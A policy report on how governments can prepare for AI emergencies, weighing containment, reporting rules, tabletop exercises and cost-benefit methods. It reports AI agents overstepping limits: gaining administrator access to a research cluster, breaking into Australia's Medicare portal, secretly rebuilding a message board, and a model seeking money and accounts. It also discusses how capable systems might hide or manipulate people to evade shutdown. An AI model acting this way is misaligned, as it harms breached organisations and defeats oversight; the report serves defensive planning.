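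A rogue deployment also needs computers, and one running outside the company would need money to rent them. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which suggests that a hidden deployment inside a developer is plausible. Surviving outside the company looks harder. Anthropic reports that none of its models copied itself out, and when Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, it tried several ways to get the money for one and failed. It then found a free service that didn't require a number, so the lack of money only delayed it.

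The last step, dependence, is mostly up to people. Stix and colleagues use "state of vulnerability" to mean that AI systems have enough access and ability that a single malfunction could cause a disaster. Developers and governments could create this state by giving AI systems wide powers over infrastructure or weapons. Stix and colleagues argue that commercial and military competition makes this likely, and that a malfunction would probably follow eventually because no complex technology avoids faults forever. But that may take decades, and they give no probability, so a ministry can't use the argument to decide how much to spend this year.

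### Warning signs and the decision to act

Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments and developers lacked clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. This gap mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's tools detected the agents' activity but the staff on duty decided that it didn't justify stopping the test. A rule requiring developers to halt a test and notify the government whenever a model reached the internet without permission could have removed the need for that judgment. It would have applied on 26 May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

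Such a rule would produce some false alarms, but probably a manageable number. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of further incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies. A small government office could read dozens of reports. It would also notice if the same contractor or kind of test appeared in several, which no single developer is well placed to see.

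Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition of loss of control with developers, consider mandatory reporting, and give employees a protected way to raise concerns. They want developers to write and rehearse escalation plans. They also warn that a model may behave differently in tests than in use, which limits what pre-release tests can establish. Mythos 5, for example, was confused about whether its targets were real. A model that mistakes the real world for a test can be as dangerous as one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

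The 2026 incidents happened in tests, with the safeguards used in released products switched off. An authority that inspected only products on sale would have seen none of them. Reporting rules and inspections therefore have to cover developers' internal use of models, including contractors' work, if they are to help against loss of control.

Governments can also help everyone learn more from incidents. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation. Greenblatt and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with the company excluded the quality of its safeguards and its plans to fix them. Investigators with legal powers could choose their own questions, as air-accident investigators do. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the incident, but prosecutors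 look for violations of the law, and a company that fears prosecution may be less frank about its mistakes.

Countries without a frontier developer can still control how they use AI. Researchers disagree about which abilities would lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues advise looking at things that are easier to observe: where an organisation uses a system, which tools the system can reach and what it has permission to do. A health ministry could let an AI system draft changes to patient records but require a person to approve them. This slows the work, and officials will be tempted to relax the rule when the system rarely makes mistakes, but the rule works even if nobody can predict how the system will fail.

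Careful limits on one system may not be enough when many systems can communicate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, imagines personal AI agents exchanging messages through email and shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board. He thinks this would supply the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. A developer could not end such an outbreak by stopping a test.

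### Containment and recovery

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it disrupts. Class 0 affects a single data centre at most, for example by isolating a system or switching it off. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 cuts off power and industrial production on a scale that could harm billions of people. By this standard, the responses to the 2026 incidents were Class 0, since the organisations could stop their own tests. For incidents like these, a government may need the authority to order a developer to stop, but it does not need to cut off the internet.

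Containing a system does not by itself remove the threat, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions too early recreates the original danger. In a small example from July, OpenAI closed one known weakness and restarted its tests without understanding why the agents had been communicating, and within days they were doing it again. An adversarial system could make removal much harder by leaving dormant copies on many devices. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres have a "safe mode" in which they could run checks before returning to normal work.

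He also proposes that a government impose the harsher classes once an incident has done roughly as much damage as the shutdown itself would do. Taken literally, this rule would delay a shutdown too long. Suppose an incident has cost $100 million, its damage doubles every day, and a network shutdown would end it at a cost of $2 billion. Under the rule, the government would wait until the fifth day, when the total bill would be at least $4 billion. An immediate shutdown would limit it to $2.1 billion. Leaders should compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it would prevent, which requires a forecast of how the incident will develop. They will rarely have a good forecast, so a plan should state in advance who makes the estimate and how confident leaders need to be in it.

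Hardening infrastructure relies less on anyone's judgement during a crisis. Gruetzemacher wants autonomous robots to need regular authorisation from equipment that people control, with this requirement built into the hardware so that software can't override it. If someone shut down a large power system with its physical off switch, two people would have to authenticate themselves in person before it could restart. He also points to research on feeding people after the loss of major infrastructure, but no state has acted on it. Food reserves would also help after a war or an ordinary cyberattack, so their value doesn't depend on how likely an AI disaster is.

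His framework leaves out how to detect and verify an incident, and it covers little about cooperation between countries. These omissions are serious because, at OpenAI and AISI, people could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, and most of the delay came before they knew. Also, no single government's shutdown order would cover an incident spread across data centres in several countries.

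### Whether anyone could stop a far more capable system

Gruetzemacher attributes the shortage of work on response partly to a belief that nobody could manage a true loss of control. He associates this position with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On this view, a system far more capable than people could anticipate their plans and reveal itself only after it had made itself impossible to stop, so a government should spend everything on preventing such a system from existing or escaping. Somani and colleagues accept a milder version, warning that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

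Even if most plausible incidents fall short of this, as the usual reply goes, that doesn't settle how to spend the money. None of the 2026 incidents is known to have gone beyond people's power to stop it, and eight of the 12 scenarios from Stix and colleagues are bounded, so recovery remains possible in them. The scenario count is weak evidence, because it reflects what researchers have written about, not how often such things would happen. The size of the losses also matters. If 99 incidents cost $1 billion each and one cost $10 trillion, a response plan that halved the damage from the 99 would save about $50 billion. Preventive measures that made the one disaster just 1% less likely would save $100 billion on average.

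A better reply is that response can prevent the worst case. A system that has only just escaped would still depend on computers that people can identify and switch off. Gruetzemacher describes this as a short period of great urgency, before the system has spread or found other resources. If governments and developers reliably caught systems at that stage, fewer would become impossible to stop. The hypothetical $10 trillion disaster would then be less likely, and some of the $100 billion would be credited to response.

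Gruetzemacher also argues that people don't have to outsmart a superior system if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits. A system can't operate a switch over a network if the switch isn't connected to one. But it might persuade a person to operate the switch, and he acknowledges that manipulation could still get round such defences. Physical controls would narrow the system's options and might make it more likely to fail or be discovered, but they can't guarantee that people would win.

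The objection is strongest when the system conceals itself. After the agents rebuilt their message board, OpenAI took 11 days to recognise the problem, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, although the models in these incidents made little effort to deceive people. A more capable system that tried to hide could remain undetected until it was too late to respond effectively. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents, which is a reason to fund alignment research as well as containment.

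Monitoring at AI developers is useful whichever side is right. It can reveal bad behavior during training, before a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and it can detect an escape while people can still reverse it. A government that has money for only one part of a response plan should fund monitoring, because it can't use the other parts until somebody notices a problem.

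## What being unprepared costs

After somebody notices a problem, a government still has to hear about it, settle who is in charge, find out what the law allows, act, and then return to normal. The harm from being unprepared is the extra damage an emergency does when any of these steps is slow, goes wrong or doesn't happen.

### How a missing step adds to the loss

| Step | What has to exist beforehand | What can happen without it |
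|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring at developers and likely targets | Harm continues unseen |
| Notify | A duty to report, and a contact who is always available | A warning waits in the wrong inbox |
| Decide who leads | A named agency | Agencies wait for one another or give conflicting orders |
| Find legal authority | Powers that lawyers have already checked | Officials hesitate, or stretch a law meant for something else |
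| Act | Tested options, including mild ones | Leaders choose between doing nothing and a shutdown |
| Recover | Backups, and conditions for lifting restrictions | Services stay off longer than necessary |

Suppose each of the six steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others. All six then work in only 53% of emergencies. If one step works just half the time, the figure falls to 30%. Repairing that step brings it back to 53%, whereas making one of the other steps perfect raises it to only 33%. A government therefore gains most by finding and repairing its weakest step.

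The damage caused by a delay also depends on how the harm builds up. An attack that does $1 million of damage a day will do $10 million during a ten-day delay. If the damage instead starts at $1 million and the total doubles every two days, it reaches $32 million after ten days. After a theft, a quick response can only give likely targets more time to prepare. Speed helps most against harm that spreads, such as that from AI agents that copy themselves from one network to another.

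### Looking for gaps in the US government

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early systematic attempt to find weak points in the federal government's preparation for AI threats. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed the ways the government could detect, prevent or respond to it, and looked for gaps. They didn't try to estimate how likely each scenario was.

In one loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a model to automate AI research, and progress accelerates until its staff no longer understand the experiments. A 2023 executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that engineers noticed during development, outside a formal test. A junior official who heard about such an ability might not have known whom to alert, and a senior one might not have seen why a model that is good at AI research was a security matter.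 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed even this limited reporting duty.

Before the emergency in the theft scenario, intelligence officials and developers have held workshops together but have no close working partnership, and the company's defences can't stop a state. In the biological scenario, some of the developer's scientists doubt the safeguards before the company publishes the model, but the government has no routine way of hearing from them. Within months, somebody finds a cheap way round the safeguards.

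Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations: regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside companies, an emergency unit, more expertise in government, written plans, drills, protection for model weights, a clear division of work between agencies, and coordination with other countries. The response has been uneven. California and New York now require companies to report some incidents, and officials have taken part in several exercises. However, independent examiners inside AI companies were still being proposed in a safety framework published in November 2026, and the events of June 2026 showed that the federal government had little in the way of a plan for handling a warning about a particular model.

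### The Medicare portal and the public inbox

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for public health insurance figures, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs, but didn't tell Australia until 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

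OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the mailbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

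The portal stayed exposed for about 89 days after the break-in. OpenAI took around 55 days to record the incident and 29 more to send the email, and the shutdown came 5 days after that. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the exposure by about 26 days. Constant monitoring of the mailbox would have shortened it by a day and a half at most. Shortening the first 55 days would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely or Services Australia to notice the intruder on its own.

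Australia's reforms deal mainly with the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That protection matters because a company that fears punishment has a reason to keep investigating before it tells anyone.

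A direct contact would also have helped. HeadTopics reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. The two sides could therefore reach each other at the highest level, but the formal warning went to a public inbox. The police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

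The portal was already closed during the four days it took to tell the Prime Minister's office, so the delay didn't expose it further. But the agent had also visited other government sites, and a central office could have warned the agencies that ran them. Such a warning would have mattered more in an attack that was still spreading.

The direct loss seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. The more serious problem was the risk that somebody else would use the same flaw while it remained open. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw but now take about ten hours. If that is right, an agency that checks its warnings once a day can be attacked before anyone has read the relevant one. A duty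 rota is an inexpensive way to get warnings read sooner.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

The US government acted much faster in June 2026, but it had no standard way to check the warning first. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury secretary. After a scramble of about 24 hours, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic on 12 June from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut down both models for everyone.

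The government lifted the controls 18 days later. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 came back only for a vetted group of American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

It is still unclear how serious the danger was. Anthropic claimed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Rasser notes that nobody has made clear whether an independent party validated Amazon's finding. An 18-day shutdown may have been justified if the technique would have given criminals the models' full hacking ability, but if Anthropic was right, customers around the world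 lost a service for very little benefit.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The department relied on export-control law, and it is unsettled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. In a real emergency, a court could have struck down the order and restored access while the danger continued. A government should therefore know which powers it can defend in court before it needs them.

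Better planning could have made the response more accurate and less disruptive. According to Anthropic, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so both governments had people who knew the model. With a plan in place, Amazon's finding could have gone straight to them. If the government had suspended access for two days while they checked it, customers would have lost access for two days instead of 18 in the event of a false alarm, and the response to a real danger would have been just as immediate. A plan could also have included milder remedies, such as blocking cybersecurity requests from unverified customers, and set out what Anthropic had to show to get the models back.

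Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and safeguards against outside influence. Critics would probably object that AI companies would capture such an agency or that politicians would abuse it. Rasser replies that the existing system already let one company's unverified claim determine what happened to another company's product. It was also hard not to suspect political motives, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March during a dispute over how the military could use its models. Published criteria would make an unjustified order easier to challenge, though they wouldn't remove political pressure. They might also make withdrawals more frequent, since an agency with clear powers would have less reason to hesitate.

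### What officials do in simulated crises

The two cases did limited damage, so they provide little evidence of how governments would cope with something worse. Crisis exercises test this by putting officials in a fictional emergency. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours practising how to share information after an attack on an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

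*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, intelligence reports blamed AI agents that were spreading around the world outside anyone's control.

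The players found it hard to choose a response before they knew who the attacker was. They wanted to prepare for further Chinese action around Taiwan if China was responsible, but to work with China immediately to close down networks if AI agents were. A government can't easily do both, so a mistake about the cause could make the emergency much worse. The players also lacked a list of the infrastructure most at risk, and they didn't know whether the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down all of them.

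They did identify some steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Exercises in Europe exposed some of the same weaknesses. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a developer the government had funded, so strong action meant admitting a mistake and harming a national champion. Then another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost whatever influence they had over the first company.

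The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer. They also didn't know which of their own systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. A government could set the threshold and survey its systems before a crisis, at little cost compared with a large cyberattack.

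Exercises on other subjects produced similar requests. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players who faced AI-assisted biological misuse wanted better early warning of outbreaks and closer monitoring of who has dangerous capabilities. Players in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* faced a Chinese campaign to exploit public anger about AI, and again struggled to identify the attacker in time. They also found that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication from federal agencies.

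These results are opinions about what would help, and a scenario's design influences them. If the organisers hide the attacker's identity, players will naturally ask for better attribution. About two-thirds of the 50 players in the Los Angeles scenario were analysts, not current or former officials, so they may have known less about what government can already do. Organisers could get stronger evidence by giving half the groups a response plan in advance and comparing their speed and decisions with the other half's. RAND's format would suit this experiment because sessions take only two hours and different groups play the same scenario.

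### What preparation has saved elsewhere

Nobody appears to have measured the cost of being unprepared for AI, so the nearest evidence comes from other emergencies. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra estimated from American data that each dollar spent preparing for natural disasters prevented about $15 of later damage. They also found that voters rewarded presidents' parties for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which gives politicians a reason to spend too little on preparation. Politicians probably face the same incentive with AI.

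The fifteenfold return on preparing for natural disasters probably doesn't apply to AI emergencies. Floods and storms recur in places that people can identify, and many defences last for decades. A flood barrier that lasts 50 years and meets a serious flood every ten years will be useful five times. An AI response plan that goes out of date after two years, for an emergency with a 5% chance of happening each year, has only about a 10% chance of being useful. If each use saved the same amount per dollar spent, the barrier would return about 50 times as much as the plan. An AI emergency might do far more damage than a flood, which would raise the return on the plan, but nobody knows by how much.

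Cyber incidents are a closer comparison. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* found that breaches cost an average of $2.66 million less at companies that had a response team and tested their plan than at companies that did neither. This doesn't prove that the plans saved the money, since well-run companies may both rehearse more and suffer less, and IBM sells security services. But these companies practise the steps that Services Australia needed in September, such as reading warnings promptly and taking a compromised system offline. Governments often need the same steps against ordinary hackers, so practising them is useful even without an AI catastrophe.

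The evidence is least useful for the worst cases. A data breach or a hurricane ends even if the response is poor, but loss of control in the strictest sense would not. Past returns on preparation are also almost no help in estimating the chance that a plan would succeed against an AI system that was actively resisting it.

### When preparation does harm

Preparation can also cause losses. A government with a shutdown procedure may use it on a false alarm. The June withdrawal might have been a response to one. After repeated false alarms, people learn to ignore warnings. Better procedures reduce this danger only if they include a way to test a warning and a quick way to reverse a shutdown.

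Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. American presidents have kept renewing the national emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. A power to seize computing equipment or shut down models could last just as long, and a leader could use it against a company for political reasons or to protect a favoured competitor. Expiry dates help only if legislators let the powers lapse, so a law should also require the government to justify each use to a court or a committee that doesn't answer to the person who ordered it.

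Plans also become outdated, and governments sometimes write them for the wrong emergency. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that the country had prepared for an influenza pandemic, under a 2011 strategy it had never updated. AI plans may become outdated faster. An American plan built on the reporting rules of October 2023 would have lost its legal basis within 15 months. The Los Angeles attack scenario was set in late 2025 or early 2026, so its assumptions about what AI agents can do already need revision.

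For a small government, the main drawback of preparing is probably the staff time it takes. If a ministry's three AI specialists spend a month planning for robot attacks, nobody reviews the system the health service wants to buy. Such a government could start by naming an incident contact and listing its exposed systems, which also helps in ordinary cyberattacks, and copy the more specialised plans from larger allies.

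## Turning the estimates into an order of priority

A government that has named an incident contact and listed its exposed systems still has to choose what to pay for next. Estimates of likelihood and harm can guide that choice if officials combine them consistently, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking.

### The basic calculation

For a single emergency, the calculation is:

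value of preparing = p × (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared) − cost

A plan's expected saving is the probability that the emergency happens while the plan is in force, multiplied by the loss the plan would prevent. Suppose a cyberattack has a 4% chance of happening in that time and would cost $50 billion without a plan or $30 billion with one. The plan saves 4% of the $20 billion difference, or $800 million on average. If it costs $500 million, its net value is $300 million. A government with a fixed budget should also compare plans by saving per dollar, $1.60 here, so that it doesn't fund one large plan when several smaller ones would achieve more together.

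This formula assumes that preparation reduces the damage and leaves the probability unchanged, as backup power for hospitals does. Other measures make the emergency less likely. To cover both kinds, officials can take the expected loss without the measure and subtract the expected loss with it and the measure's cost.

Saeri and colleagues report how far the experts on MIT's panel thought pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of each catastrophe by 2030. The table gives the dollar value of those reductions before subtracting any costs, first if every catastrophe costs $100 billion, the lowest financial loss that counted as catastrophic, and then if misalignment catastrophes cost ten times as much.

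| Risk | Fall in probability | Saving if all cost $100 billion | Saving if misalignment costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 10 points | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 9 points | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Misalignment | 8 points | $8 billion | $80 billion |

If losses are equal, misuse ranks slightly ahead of loss of control. The estimate for dangerous capabilities includes some loss of control, so it is better to compare the $9 billion saving for weapons and cyberattacks with the $8 billion saving for misalignment. That order reverses if the average misalignment catastrophe costs over 12.5% more than the average misuse catastrophe, which could happen if only a few misalignment catastrophes were enormous. If one in ten cost $1 trillion and the rest cost $100 billion, the average would be $190 billion and the saving would be $15.2 billion.

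The order can change back if many misuse catastrophes would be large pandemics. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million Americans would count as a $10 trillion loss. If many misuse catastrophes were that size, misuse would easily come first. The panel's answers don't show how many would be, because participants gave a single probability for all losses in the top level, which ran from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A ranking based on those answers therefore depends mostly on an assumption about severity that the experts didn't provide.

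Costs could change the order too. If the misuse programme cost $3 billion and the loss-of-control programme $1 billion, then at equal losses the net savings would be $6 billion for misuse and $7 billion for loss of control. Saeri and colleagues' ranking leaves out costs, and they acknowledge that it is not a cost-benefit analysis. They also cite ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, but that advice doesn't account for how much the effort would achieve.

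### When one emergency makes another more likely

The basic formula treats each emergency separately, so it undervalues preventing theft, which also makes misuse less likely. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being stolen. The chance of catastrophic misuse is 5% if nobody steals the model and 20% if somebody does. The overall chance of misuse is then 6.5% (90% × 5%, plus 10% × 20%). Preventing the theft would lower it to 5%, a drop of 1.5 percentage points. If the misuse would cost $100 billion, preventing the theft is worth $1.5 billion in avoided misuse, in addition to whatever the developer and its country would lose from the theft itself.

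Theft can also lead to loss of control if the thief drops the developer's precautions. Suppose that loss of control has a 1% chance without a theft and a 3% chance after one, and would cost $1 trillion. Preventing theft then lowers the probability of loss of control by 0.2 points. That is much smaller than the 1.5-point reduction for misuse, but it avoids $2 billion in expected losses. A government that ranked theft only by its direct damage would miss the benefits of reducing both misuse and loss of control.

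Preventing theft is less valuable if the stolen model gives the thief only a small advantage. If anyone could download a nearly equal model, there might be a 15% chance of misuse even without the theft. The overall chance would be 15.5%, and preventing the theft would lower it by only half a percentage point.

Measures against different emergencies also affect one another. If a government has already halved the chance of misuse, with or without theft, preventing theft lowers that chance by only 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.5. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, suppose that an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and that an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of the outbreak, and monitoring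 wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that the outbreak destroys that potential. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point.

Some measures, by contrast, are worth more together than separately. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June 2026, but it achieved nothing because no rule required staff to stop the test. Such a rule would also be useless without an alarm. A government that scored the two separately might reject both, so it should compare sensible packages as well as individual measures.

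### Measures that work in several emergencies

Shared measures may deserve more money than any measure aimed at a single scenario. Suppose a reporting system costs $100 million and reduces the expected losses from misuse, theft and loss of control by $60 million each. A specialised misuse measure costs the same and reduces the expected loss from misuse by $120 million. If a separate agency handles each scenario, all three will reject the reporting system, because each would pay $100 million for a benefit of $60 million. The misuse agency will buy the specialised measure, and the government will gain a net $20 million. The reporting system would reduce expected losses by $180 million in total, for a net gain of $80 million.

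A central budget would avoid this mistake and also protect the government against wrong estimates. If misuse were only a fifth as likely as officials thought, the specialised measure would save $24 million, less than half its cost, while the reporting system would still save $132 million.

Real measures can have this property because different dangers often come from the same model. Saeri and colleagues point out that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a developer can reduce several risks at once by aligning it better, securing its weights or filtering its answers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington policy institute CNAS, recommends that the US government build three general capacities, which are awareness of what AI systems can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and incident response. For instance, a technical team that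 can test a model independently could judge a claim about weakened safeguards or help investigate an escape.

Officials still have to avoid counting the same prevented attack under both theft and misuse. A general measure can be too vague to help with any particular risk. For example, a crisis committee that knows nothing about pathogens can't do the work of a public health laboratory.

### What cost-benefit studies of catastrophe find

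Governments routinely put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when deciding whether to build a safer road. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that these dangers together have a 17% chance of causing one within a century, or about 1.85% within a decade. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

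The rest is arithmetic:

1. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in a global catastrophe. A reduction of 0.1 points would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Benefits ten years away count for less than immediate ones. With a discount of 7% a year, the value falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

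These assumptions are deliberately cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. Neither result includes benefits to people in other countries.

The weakest assumption is the reduction of 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Their judgment is plausible, but nobody has measured the reduction. The cautious version breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so it leaves little room for error.

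AI also accounts for very little of the package. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. This modest requirement makes a good case for spending more on AI emergencies. But the calculation doesn't divide the money between misuse, theft and loss of control, so it doesn't show how to rank them.

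In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers only AI and starts by comparing it with COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

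His model has a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Returns diminish as spending rises, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The model gives no weight to future generations.

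The same model can recommend spending nothing. Jones derives an approximate test that multiplies three numbers:

- the share of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline;
- the number of years available for spending, which is 10;
- the value of the lives at stake in the avoidable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP, which is 0.6.

The product is 3, and any result above 1 justifies at least some spending. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs.

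Effectiveness is therefore crucial, and Jones had to make assumptions about it. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* notes that many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's simulations don't allow for spending to increase the risk. Lashkari adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Their drawbacks would then include any delay or loss of AI's benefits.

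Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions the value Jones puts on the lives at stake. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or the whole species. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the risk from asteroids, which implies that it valued each American life at around $0.75 million over ten years. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's figure. With the lower value, the product in Jones's test falls from 3 to 0.3 and the recommended budget is zero.

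Spending on asteroids shows what a government was willing to pay, which may be less than it should have paid. Chevalier suggests that the public may understand small risks poorly, and she agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI. But the comparison shows how much Jones's very large percentages depend on treating extinction as the sum of individual deaths, each valued at the figure agencies use for road accidents.

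In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner arrive at similarly large numbers. They find that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI, even under some of the lowest expert estimates of the risk. This assumes that the payment removes the danger completely. No government can guarantee that, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on what a real programme with uncertain results might be worth.

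These studies also raise a problem for any country that acts alone. If an American programme prevents human extinction, Americans pay for it but people everywhere benefit. Chevalier warns that other countries may leave the spending to the richest. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. A small country that considers only its own citizens would put hospital backup power ahead of alignment research, because almost all the benefit of the research would go to people elsewhere, while its own citizens would get nearly all the benefit of the backup power. It might sensibly reverse that order if its allies agreed to share the cost of the research.

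### Choosing without reliable probabilities

All these calculations need a probability, but the available estimates for AI emergencies differ enormously. Several decision rules work with a range of probabilities or with none. An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters.

Suppose preparing for an emergency costs $2 billion and reduces the loss from $100 billion to $40 billion. Preparation saves $60 billion if the emergency happens, so it has a lower expected cost only if the probability is above 3.3% (2 divided by 60). At 1%, a government would lose $1 billion on average without preparing and $2.4 billion if it prepared, so it should not spend the money on preparing.

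Minimax regret gives a different answer. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the best choice, given what happened. If a government doesn't prepare and the emergency happens, it loses 100. Had it prepared, it would have lost 42 (40 in damage and 2 for the preparation), so its regret is 58. If it prepares and the emergency never happens, its regret is the 2 it spent on preparation. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smaller maximum regret, so the government prepares. Because the rule ignores probability, the government would prepare whether the chance of the emergency was 1% or one in a billion.

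A less extreme approach is to agree on a range of probabilities. Lashkari raises the possibility of judging each option by the worst probability in the range. Officials could also use expected costs to calculate each option's largest regret within the range. The table applies each method to the same example, assuming experts agree only that the probability is between 0% and 5%.

| Method | Result without preparing | Result with preparing | Choice |
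|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at the middle of the range, 2.5% | 2.5 | 3 | Don't prepare |
| Expected cost at the worst probability, 5% | 5 | 4 | Prepare |
| Largest regret within the range | 1 | 2 | Don't prepare |
| Largest regret with no probabilities | 58 | 2 | Prepare |

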